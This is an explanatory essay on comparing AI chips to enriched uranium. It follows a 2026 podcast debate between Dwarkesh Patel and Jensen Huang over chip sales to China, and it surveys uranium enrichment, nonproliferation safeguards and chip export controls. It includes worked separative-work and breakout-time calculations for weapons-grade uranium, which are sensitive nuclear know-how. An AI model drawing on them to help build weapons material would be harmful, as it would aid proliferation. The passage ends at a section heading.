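# Comparing AI chips to enriched uranium: when offensive cyber capability should justify restricting chip sales

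## Where the comparison came from

Some people compare the chips behind modern artificial intelligence (AI) to enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons. They argue that both are physical goods that few can produce, that both have peaceful and dangerous uses, and that a government should therefore be slow to sell either to a rival. Researchers drew the parallel in 2024 to help people think about regulation. By 2026, it had become an argument about hacking. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang, who then ran the chip company Nvidia, whether the United States should sell China the hardware to run AI systems that find thousands of software flaws. Huang called the comparison illogical.

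### Chips, models and export controls

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that AI systems need, which are mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the term only for high-end data-centre chips, which excludes the graphics cards in home computers. The processing power that a stock of chips supplies is called compute.

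Developers use compute in two ways. The first is training, which produces a model from data. The model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Once training ends, the weights more or less are the model, and anyone who gets hold of them can copy them like any other file.

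Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to work through a long task. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips, but running a single copy takes far fewer, so a developer with a large stock can run many copies at once. A country that buys more chips can train a stronger model or run more copies of the models it already has, and the argument about hacking draws on both.

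A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could fix it don't know about. The name means they have had zero days to prepare. Because no patch exists, an attacker who finds such a flaw and builds a working attack on it can break into systems whose owners have installed every update.

An export control is a legal rule that forbids certain sales abroad or requires a licence for them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The seller applies for a licence, naming the goods and the buyer, and the bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

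In October 2022 the bureau began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of the machines used to make such chips. The stated aim was to keep China's armed forces from using advanced computing to develop weapons and plan operations, and its security services from using it for repression. Around the end of 2025 President Trump relaxed the restrictions, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 chip to Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

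### Earlier versions of the comparison

The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, has an appendix called "The Compute-Uranium Analogy". It compares the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, to a low level for reactors or a high level for weapons. On the AI side, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model whose capability falls below or above some threshold. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could in principle monitor them. Both materials also have a numerical measure of quality, which is the enrichment level for uranium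 and operations per watt for chips.

The group mainly concluded from this that governments might track chips from the factory to the data centre, much as nuclear authorities record who makes nuclear material, where it goes and how its owners use and dispose of it. Sastry and colleagues did not prescribe a particular policy, let alone an embargo on one country, and they called the analogy imperfect. In a footnote, they raised a rather damaging objection to it. Chips process data, which makes them more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. They also pointed out that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights, which would let a moderately skilled person avoid the expense of training.

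Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turned the analogy into a proposal. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their goal was "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and would verify the disposal of obsolete ones. The chips could also carry software that estimates their location and disables them in the wrong country. The proposal rested on the claim that the amount of compute does much to determine what an AI system can do, as the amount of nuclear material influences the yield of a bomb.

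Hendrycks and colleagues aimed this regime mainly at "rogue actors" rather than China. By this they meant terrorist groups and small pariah states that might use AI to make bioweapons or hack critical infrastructure. For the rivalry between great powers they relied on deterrence, on the theory that no state will make a bid for dominance if the others can sabotage its AI projects first. The division is not absolute, since their example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. Still, Washington and Beijing could both want to keep chips from terrorists, while Beijing would hardly want a ban on sales to China.

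Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared the chips to nuclear weapons rather than enriched uranium. The earliest published version of his remark dates from 20 January 2026, when he gave an interview about the H200 decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The quotation in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) continues with a boast that Boeing, the American aircraft maker, made the casings.

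Amodei used the line again on a panel at the same meeting, where the point of the Boeing detail is clearer. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator asked about the government's argument that sales would bind China into American supply chains. Amodei replied that this might make sense for something like telecoms, but he thought that selling a technology as significant as AI amounted to arming North Korea because the deal earned Boeing some profit. The written version is in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January. In it, he imagines a seller of nuclear weapons "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing" and counting that as an American win.

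Amodei's main fear in the essay is that the Chinese government could use powerful AI to build a totalitarian state and possibly to conquer other countries. Hacking is less central to his case. He expected AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious threat, but he gave them less space than biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up. He argued for withholding chips on the grounds that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. On the Davos panel he added that without the chip sales the race would come down to companies such as his own and Google DeepMind, which he was confident could agree on a slower pace.

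By early 2026, people were using nuclear comparisons to support three policies: tracking chips everywhere, denying them to terrorists and denying them to China. Evidence for one of these policies is not evidence for the others. For example, a register of chips could be worth having even if a ban on sales to China would achieve nothing.

### The exchange between Patel and Huang

The Dwarkesh Podcast released the interview on 15 April 2026. Patel opened the part on China by saying he did not know whether selling chips there was good or bad, and that he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests. He had argued the opposite side when Amodei was on the show. The case he put to Huang therefore may not reflect his own view.

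He started from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier and kept from general release because of its skill at finding zero-days. He asked whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese companies or the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it.

Huang first answered that the chips were irrelevant. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly mundane computing capacity, and that China already had plenty of it. He thought it would be safer for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for.

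Patel granted that China would eventually reach this level of capability, but cited estimates that it had about a tenth of the compute of the United States. He argued that American developers had got there first because they had more compute, and that Anthropic could use its lead to let American companies patch their software before the model came out. Compute also limits how many copies of a trained model can run, and he argued that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

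Huang denied that China was short of compute. He said it had abundant energy and empty data centres with the power on, so it could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. He also said it had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about. When Patel said the Huawei 910C had between a third and half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that the Chinese used twice as many.

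Huang's reasons for selling were both commercial and strategic. He said half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he wanted them to keep building for Nvidia's hardware. If they switched to Huawei's, he argued, Chinese models would end up running best on Chinese chips, and as those models spread to India, the Middle East and Africa, the chips would spread too. Patel doubted that buyers get locked in like this. He pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on three different kinds of chip, and that Tesla and Apple had sold very good products in China without stopping local rivals from taking over the market.

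The nuclear comparisons came up partway through the conversation. Patel quoted Amodei's line about Boeing, which Huang called "lunacy". Patel then compared AI chips to uranium, which also has good and bad uses but which, he said, we still do not want to send to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and illogical, but gave no reason at that point. Patel asked how compute could not be a weapon if it ran a model that could attack all American software through zero-days. Huang returned to dialogue with China and the need for American companies to win in every layer of the AI industry, including chips.

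Patel then retreated to a weaker claim, that any additional compute helps, whether to train a better model or to run more copies. He said he was not proposing a key threshold. He conceded that compute is not a nuclear weapon, but said it "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang objected that the same could be said of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips.

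Huang did not explain the word "lousy" until Patel brought up uranium a second time. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves," Huang said. Patel asked why Chinese companies were then buying from Nvidia, and Huang said that Nvidia's chips were better. This looked like a contradiction to Patel, because either the chips are better and China gains something it could not make at home, or China would do the same thing without them. Huang disagreed, saying that people take the only choice they have when there is no better one.

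Huang and Patel were closer than the tone suggests. Huang agreed that it would be bad if Chinese companies reached the next Mythos first. He also said nobody was advocating shipping everything to China, and that the United States should always have the best chips and have them first. But when Patel asked him to set the benefits aside and acknowledge that selling chips could harm security, Huang responded with the harm of giving up the market.

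He returned to the subject as a guest speaker on a Stanford course about AI systems, this time objecting to the comparison with atomic bombs. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that Huang told the students that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. "That analogy is stupid," he said. He has also said on BG2Pod, a podcast hosted by investors, "Everybody needs AI. Nobody needs atomic bombs." This is a fair objection to Amodei's version of the comparison. It is weaker against the uranium version, because plenty of people need what enriched uranium produces, and because most of that billion must own graphics cards rather than the data-centre chips in dispute.

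### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips, so every sale that Washington blocks loses it revenue and gives Huawei an opening. Huang told Patel that China makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry, and that Nvidia used to have a very large share of the Chinese market and no longer does.

Anthropic sells access to AI models and competes with Chinese developers. A rule that keeps those developers short of compute helps Anthropic compete, and may also leave more chips for American buyers, who say they are limited by compute. Huang alleged this benefit in the interview when he complained that the United States was conceding a market "all for the benefit of one company".

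In November 2025, however, Nvidia and Microsoft said they planned to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek noted, and by the time of the Davos remark Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) was describing Nvidia as a major investor. Amodei had told an interviewer in December that the partnership had not changed his view of chip sales, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO's View 'Hasn't Changed' On Nvidia Chip Sales To China*. That he was criticising one of his own backers counts somewhat in his favour, but not a great deal, because Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors whoever its investors were.

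### Questions the exchange left open

Much of the interview turned on matters of fact that neither man could settle on the spot, and a few that neither raised.

- Do countries really refuse to sell each other enriched uranium? Patel took it for granted and Huang never challenged it.
- If chips belong in a nuclear comparison at all, are they the uranium, the centrifuge or the bomb?
- How much compute does it take to train a model that can hack as well as Mythos, and did China already have that much in April 2026?
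- Once a country has some compute, how much more damage could it do with each further shipment?
- If Nvidia stopped selling, how much of the shortfall could Huawei make up, and how quickly?
- Would American companies and agencies actually use the extra months to fix their software?
- Huang expects a future in which thousands of AI agents stand guard around each powerful one. Do more chips help the guards as much as the attackers?
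- How much would the United States lose if Chinese developers stopped building on Nvidia's hardware, and how large would a gain in security have to be to make up for it?

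## How trade in enriched uranium is controlled

Countries sell each other enriched uranium. American power stations rely heavily on foreign suppliers, and the United States has an agreement with China that lets American companies sell reactor fuel there. These sales come with conditions, which are easier to understand knowing how close reactor fuel is to bomb material.

### From natural uranium to weapons grade

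Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and some advanced designs need up to 20%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, sets its main threshold at 20%. Its safeguards glossary classes uranium below that level as low enriched and uranium at or above it as high enriched, which a bomb-maker could use without enriching it further.

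The 20% line is partly a convention. Some experts think uranium enriched to just 12% could be made to explode, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026), although such a weapon would need far more material and be much harder to build.

The two forms of uranium are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules press towards the wall, so the operator can draw off gas that is richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them into a network called a cascade.

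Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp described the danger of centrifuge enrichment in Physics Today (2008). Even early centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade in only 30 to 40 stages. A country with a fuel plant can feed the finished fuel material back through the same machines and start producing highly enriched uranium within days.

### How much of the work goes into reactor fuel

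Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, defines separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and the separating power of each.

There is also a formula for the work that a given job requires. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns out P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste, which engineers call tails. Let f, p and w be the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The separative work S is then:

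S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

No uranium is lost during enrichment, so F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w, which gives F = P(p − w) / (f − w). MIT's class handout *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the formulas and adds that the energy and equipment needed are both proportional to S.

By these formulas, making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails of 0.3%, takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 units of work. The same kilogram can be made from 24.2 kilograms of 4% uranium, a typical level for reactor fuel. Producing that 4% uranium takes about 5.28 units per kilogram, or about 128 units in total. Enriching it from 4% to 90% takes only another 65, so 66% of the work is already done when the uranium reaches the level of reactor fuel.

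If the second step leaves tails with the natural concentration of uranium-235 instead of 0.3%, it uses more fuel but requires less work, and the first step's share of the total work rises to 74%.

Enriching uranium from its natural level of 0.7% uranium-235 to 4% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, because the work depends largely on how much unwanted uranium has to be removed. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 4%, it is one in 25, so the plant has already removed roughly 115 of the original 140 atoms, and only about two dozen unwanted ones are left.

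Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to bring it to weapons grade. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Goldston calculates that 99% of the work of bringing that uranium to weapons grade was already done.

### Significant quantities and breakout time

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. For natural uranium, it is 10 tonnes of total uranium.

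Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to build it. It depends on the number of centrifuges and the enrichment of the starting material. Goldston estimates that a cascade of 175 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges does 912 units of enrichment work a year. A significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, weighs about 27.8 kilograms at 90% enrichment. Producing it takes about 5,360 units from natural uranium or 1,810 from 4% fuel, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. One cascade would need almost six years from natural uranium, almost two from 4% fuel and, by Goldston's figures, 25 days from Iran's 60% material. Ten cascades would take a tenth of the time.

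The country would still have to turn the material into metal parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks from a compound of highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium, including the time to enrich it further.

These numbers give nuclear policy a physical threshold. Officials can ask how many kilograms a buyer has, at what enrichment, and how many weeks the buyer would need to build a bomb after deciding to. Inspectors use the same figures to schedule their visits, which they aim to make often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections.

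The exact figures are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the IAEA's figure for plutonium, the other common bomb material, is 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy uses 4. Adopting the lower figure would roughly double the inspections needed from an agency that is already short of money. Still, the dispute is over where to set the threshold. Whatever figure officials choose, a uranium bomb needs enough uranium-235 at a high enough concentration to explode.

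### The treaty and the inspectors

The international rules start from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Article III applies this promise to trade. Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. No member may supply them with such material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material comes under those safeguards. The article also requires safeguards to avoid hampering the international exchange of nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Article IV goes further. In return for giving up the bomb, countries got a promise that members would facilitate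 the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for civilian nuclear use.

Safeguards begin with accounting. A government gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility, records the material that enters and leaves, and reports the totals. Inspectors check the records by counting items, taking samples for laboratory analysis, making sure seals are intact and reviewing camera footage. They also calculate whether any material is missing, which can reveal someone removing small amounts that would eventually add up to enough for a bomb.

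Safeguards coverage varies by country. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan apply only to particular items, unlike in most member states. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency inspects facilities that it selects from a list each government offers.

None of this physically stops a country from building a bomb. Safeguards are meant to deter cheating by making early detection likely, but other governments have to respond when cheating is detected. In the 1990s the IAEA had to deal with undeclared nuclear activities in countries that had agreed to full safeguards. In response, it adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997, under which governments give the agency more information and its inspectors wider access.

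### Suppliers' lists and American agreements

Exporting countries coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has published guidelines since 1978. Part 1 contains a "trigger list" of nuclear material, reactors and specially designed equipment whose export requires safeguards. Part 2 covers dual-use goods that could make a major contribution to a bomb. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of these dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. If one country refused a sale, the buyer would often go to another.

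The group is much stricter about enrichment plants than about fuel, so a country can qualify to buy fuel but not the plant to make it. Under the group's guidelines, as reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), suppliers should authorise the transfer of an enrichment plant only if the recipient meets a set of conditions, which include belonging to the NPT and fully complying with it.

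The United States adds its own requirements. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, it must conclude an agreement with another country before exporting reactors, their critical parts or fuel there, and Congress must have a chance to review the agreement (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). The partner must commit to nine nonproliferation criteria. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) counts 26 such agreements as of January 2019, covering 49 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA.

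The U.S. nuclear cooperation agreement with China took effect almost 13 years after President Reagan sent it to Congress in 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) attributes the delay to Congress, which first demanded assurances about China's nuclear exports and then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. President Clinton certified in 1998 that China had met Congress's conditions.

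The two governments signed a replacement in 2015, to last 30 years. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (2015), allows the sale or lease of low-enriched uranium for reactors, in amounts that both sides agree are necessary. The main conditions are:

- The buyer may not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, although a military base may draw electricity from a grid that the reactor supplies.
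- Material sent to China comes under China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
- The buyer may not enrich the uranium to 20% or more, or pass it to a third country, without the seller's consent.
- If one side breaks the terms, the other may suspend cooperation. The conditions on use, transfer and inspection continue to apply to material already delivered, even after the agreement ends.

The agreement excludes enrichment plants and the secret technology behind them unless the two governments amend it. Each export also needs its own licence, so the US government can still refuse a particular sale.

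China already has nuclear weapons and may keep some of its facilities away from inspectors. The conditions can make it harder for American material to help China's armed forces or reach another country, but they cannot keep China from having a bomb, as they might for a country without one.

### What Patel's comparison left out

Countries do send each other enriched uranium, so Patel was wrong to assume otherwise in the interview with Huang. Patel interrupted Huang as he was asking, "Who's sending enriched—". Enrichment is an international business, with an average price of $106.97 per separative work unit in 2023, according to Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*. In May 2026 the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained that the US depended too heavily on foreign uranium and enrichment.

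Nuclear trade with China has gone well beyond a signed agreement. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse sold China four reactors in a deal that was announced at $8 billion and included nuclear fuel. Westinghouse also agreed to transfer the technology so that Chinese companies could eventually build the reactors themselves. Some members of Congress objected to the transfer, but it went ahead.

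Patel could fairly reply that countries choose their customers carefully. Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote in Physics Today in 2008 that the fuel market had worked mainly between friendly countries and that no state had yet supplied an enemy. Still, rivals do trade with each other. The United States banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024, but the Arms Control Association reports that waivers allow some imports until January 2028.

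So someone who wants to treat chips like uranium could consistently support selling them to China under supervision. Belfield proposes a similar arrangement, an NPT for AI chips under which countries could import advanced chips if they had a certified system for regulating AI. If chips are more like centrifuges than fuel, the nuclear precedent gives much less support for selling them, because suppliers rarely export centrifuges.

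### How well the controls have worked

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb. That is a good record for a technology from the 1940s, but there have been serious failures.

The worst leak of enrichment technology came from a company in a friendly country. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for the enrichment company Urenco. He took them back to Pakistan and built the plant that fuelled the country's first bomb. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya on the black market. Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting. North Korea reportedly dealt with him too.

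North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Iran stayed in the treaty but hid its centrifuge programme for more than 15 years, until outsiders exposed it in 2002. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists pre-revolutionary Iran among the countries whose cooperation agreements with Washington later lapsed. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of all four of its declared enrichment sites, and it had still not let them in when American bombing resumed in 2026, according to Scientific American. As a result, estimates of its breakout time became very wide, with Iran Watch's ranging from less than a month, once Iran had working cascades again, to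 several years, depending on how much material and equipment it could recover.

Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser who co-wrote the *Physics Today* article, thinks controls on technology can no longer do what governments expect of them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. He drew on the history of centrifuge programmes in some twenty countries and on declassified American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide, since they use little electricity and leak very little gas.

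If Kemp is right, something other than a shortage of technology must explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, had stopped short of building a weapon. He attributes this to their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation and to a widespread norm against the bomb. He wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek nuclear weapons.

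He accepts that controls can still hamper a badly organised state, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. His case is stronger against controls on centrifuges than against conditions on fuel. In their 2008 article, Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculated that a country could break out about three times faster with low-enriched uranium than with natural uranium. They recommended keeping enriched uranium away from the plant and in a chemical form that centrifuges can't use directly. But they warned that this would do little if the plant were very large, because the country could then break out quickly even with natural uranium.

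## Where chips resemble uranium and where they do not

Nuclear suppliers sell reactor fuel under conditions but rarely sell centrifuges, so both sides of the debate over chip sales can cite a precedent. Which precedent applies depends on whether an AI chip is more like reactor fuel or a centrifuge.

### What corresponds to what

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because a chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. In this analogy, the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

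| Nuclear item | AI counterpart | How suppliers treat the nuclear item |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Data | Sell it under safeguards |
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Rarely export it |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Rarely export it |
| Low-enriched uranium | Model below a dangerous level of capability | Sell it under conditions |
| Highly enriched uranium | Model above that level | Require consent before a buyer makes it from their fuel |

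This mapping covers training but leaves out inference. Centrifuges are no longer needed once the uranium is rich enough, but a model needs chips whenever it runs. Chips used for inference are more like missiles, since a warhead is of little use to a country that can't deliver it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that governments have a separate export regime for missiles, whereas a rule on chips would have to cover both training and inference.

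If chips are like reactor fuel, the obvious model is the 2015 agreement with China, which allows sales under conditions. Suppliers usually refuse to sell centrifuges, and they have a good reason for the difference. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a buyer who breaks the terms has a limited stock and needs the next delivery, whereas a centrifuge keeps enriching whatever its owner feeds it. Chips are closer to centrifuges, because they also keep working on whatever their owner loads.

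Patel's comparison would therefore have been stronger if he had said "centrifuges" instead of "enriched uranium", because his claim that countries don't want to send them abroad would have been roughly true. But even that comparison wouldn't have settled what to do about China. Suppliers withhold centrifuges mainly to stop countries that can't enrich uranium from starting. China already enriches uranium and makes AI chips, so a sale would add to a capacity it already has.

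American chip policy in 2026 nonetheless looks more like the trade in reactor fuel, where sales also come with conditions. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration attached conditions in January when it decided to let China buy some chips. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, and an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of any model they train on the chips without informing the US government.

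### Whether governments can find, withhold and count chips

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a good target for regulation: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Enriched uranium has the first three to a high degree, which is much of why nuclear safeguards work.

Large collections of chips are easy to find. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, slightly older chips of the same generation as the H200, draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields. Only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Scott Kemp warned that centrifuge plants are much easier to hide. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, but they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden like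 this.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. An IAEA inspector can take a sample of uranium and have a laboratory measure its enrichment, but there is no equally direct test for how chips are being used. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that the chips were training a model, not whether the model was learning to break into computers.

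A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or cut its network connection, and while one person is using its processing power, nobody else can. Algorithms are different because anyone who has read a published one can use it.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), political scientist Michael Horowitz and analyst Lauren Kahn argue that access to chips is too hard to control for chips to play the role of uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They say chips don't meet this condition because smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer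 needs.

Nuclear technology didn't meet this standard either, as Khan's black market in centrifuge parts showed. Chips are easier to smuggle than uranium, but very few countries could build a modern AI chip, while Kemp thinks nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge. It therefore isn't clear which technology is easier to control. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, but they reject the hope of locking the technology down for good. Patel wasn't relying on that hope, since he expected China to out-manufacture everybody eventually and was worried about the next few years.

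Chips are easy to count, and their speed, memory and bandwidth can be measured. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Patel cited a ratio of ten to one in processing power. Both could be right, because American chips are faster on average. But CSIS warns that national totals don't show whether China can bring enough of its compute together, which it considers the decisive question. Highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is about enough for a bomb wherever it is, whereas a million chips could form one training cluster or be scattered among a thousand companies.

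### Who can make the chips

The supply of AI chips was more concentrated in 2024 than the supply of most nuclear equipment. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Belfield adds that all the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could run a control regime on its own.

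China's manufacturers have partly got around this. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that supplies Huawei, has no EUV machines, so it uses older equipment to print fine patterns in several passes. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips are usable. SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the cost, and they can produce small amounts of chips close to the frontier. Huang was therefore right that China can make AI chips itself, but that doesn't mean it can make as many as it wants. AEI worries that it might soon be able to.

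Opinions differ on how long the concentration will last. Belfield thought in 2024 that it was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future because it had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build. Horowitz and Kahn call it temporary. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated. A good control system takes years to build, and Ansari fears that building one will take about as long as the concentration lasts.

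### Two proposals for a uranium-style regime

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, which they say has held while compute grew by a factor of a million billion. A correlation over that large a range is good evidence that a terrorist group with a few chips will be very far behind OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about a rival with a third or a tenth of America's compute, whose models might be only slightly worse. The argument therefore supports keeping chips from rogue actors, which was their main purpose, better than it supports a ban on sales to China.

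After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might be persuaded to guard its AI chips for the same reason. Patel did not have that role in mind for China.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, an NPT for chips, would let countries import large quantities of advanced chips only if an international agency found that they were enforcing its safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. The exporting countries could start with a register of chips, based on reports from just six companies, and later add random audits and security features in the chips themselves. A country that failed the test could get access later by meeting the conditions. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first, but points out that the agreement would at least give it a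 way to regain access to chips, unlike the export controls of 2024.

A rival probably would not accept such a bargain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. That treaty offered a great deal in return for restrictions, while a ban on chip sales to China would offer nothing, so the treaty is a weak precedent for a ban.

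Hatz also argues that comparing two technologies can be worthwhile even where they differ, because it is useful to know when a nuclear measure would fail for AI. Some differences between chips and uranium rule out particular policies, while others only mean that officials would need different tools.

### The breadth of civilian use

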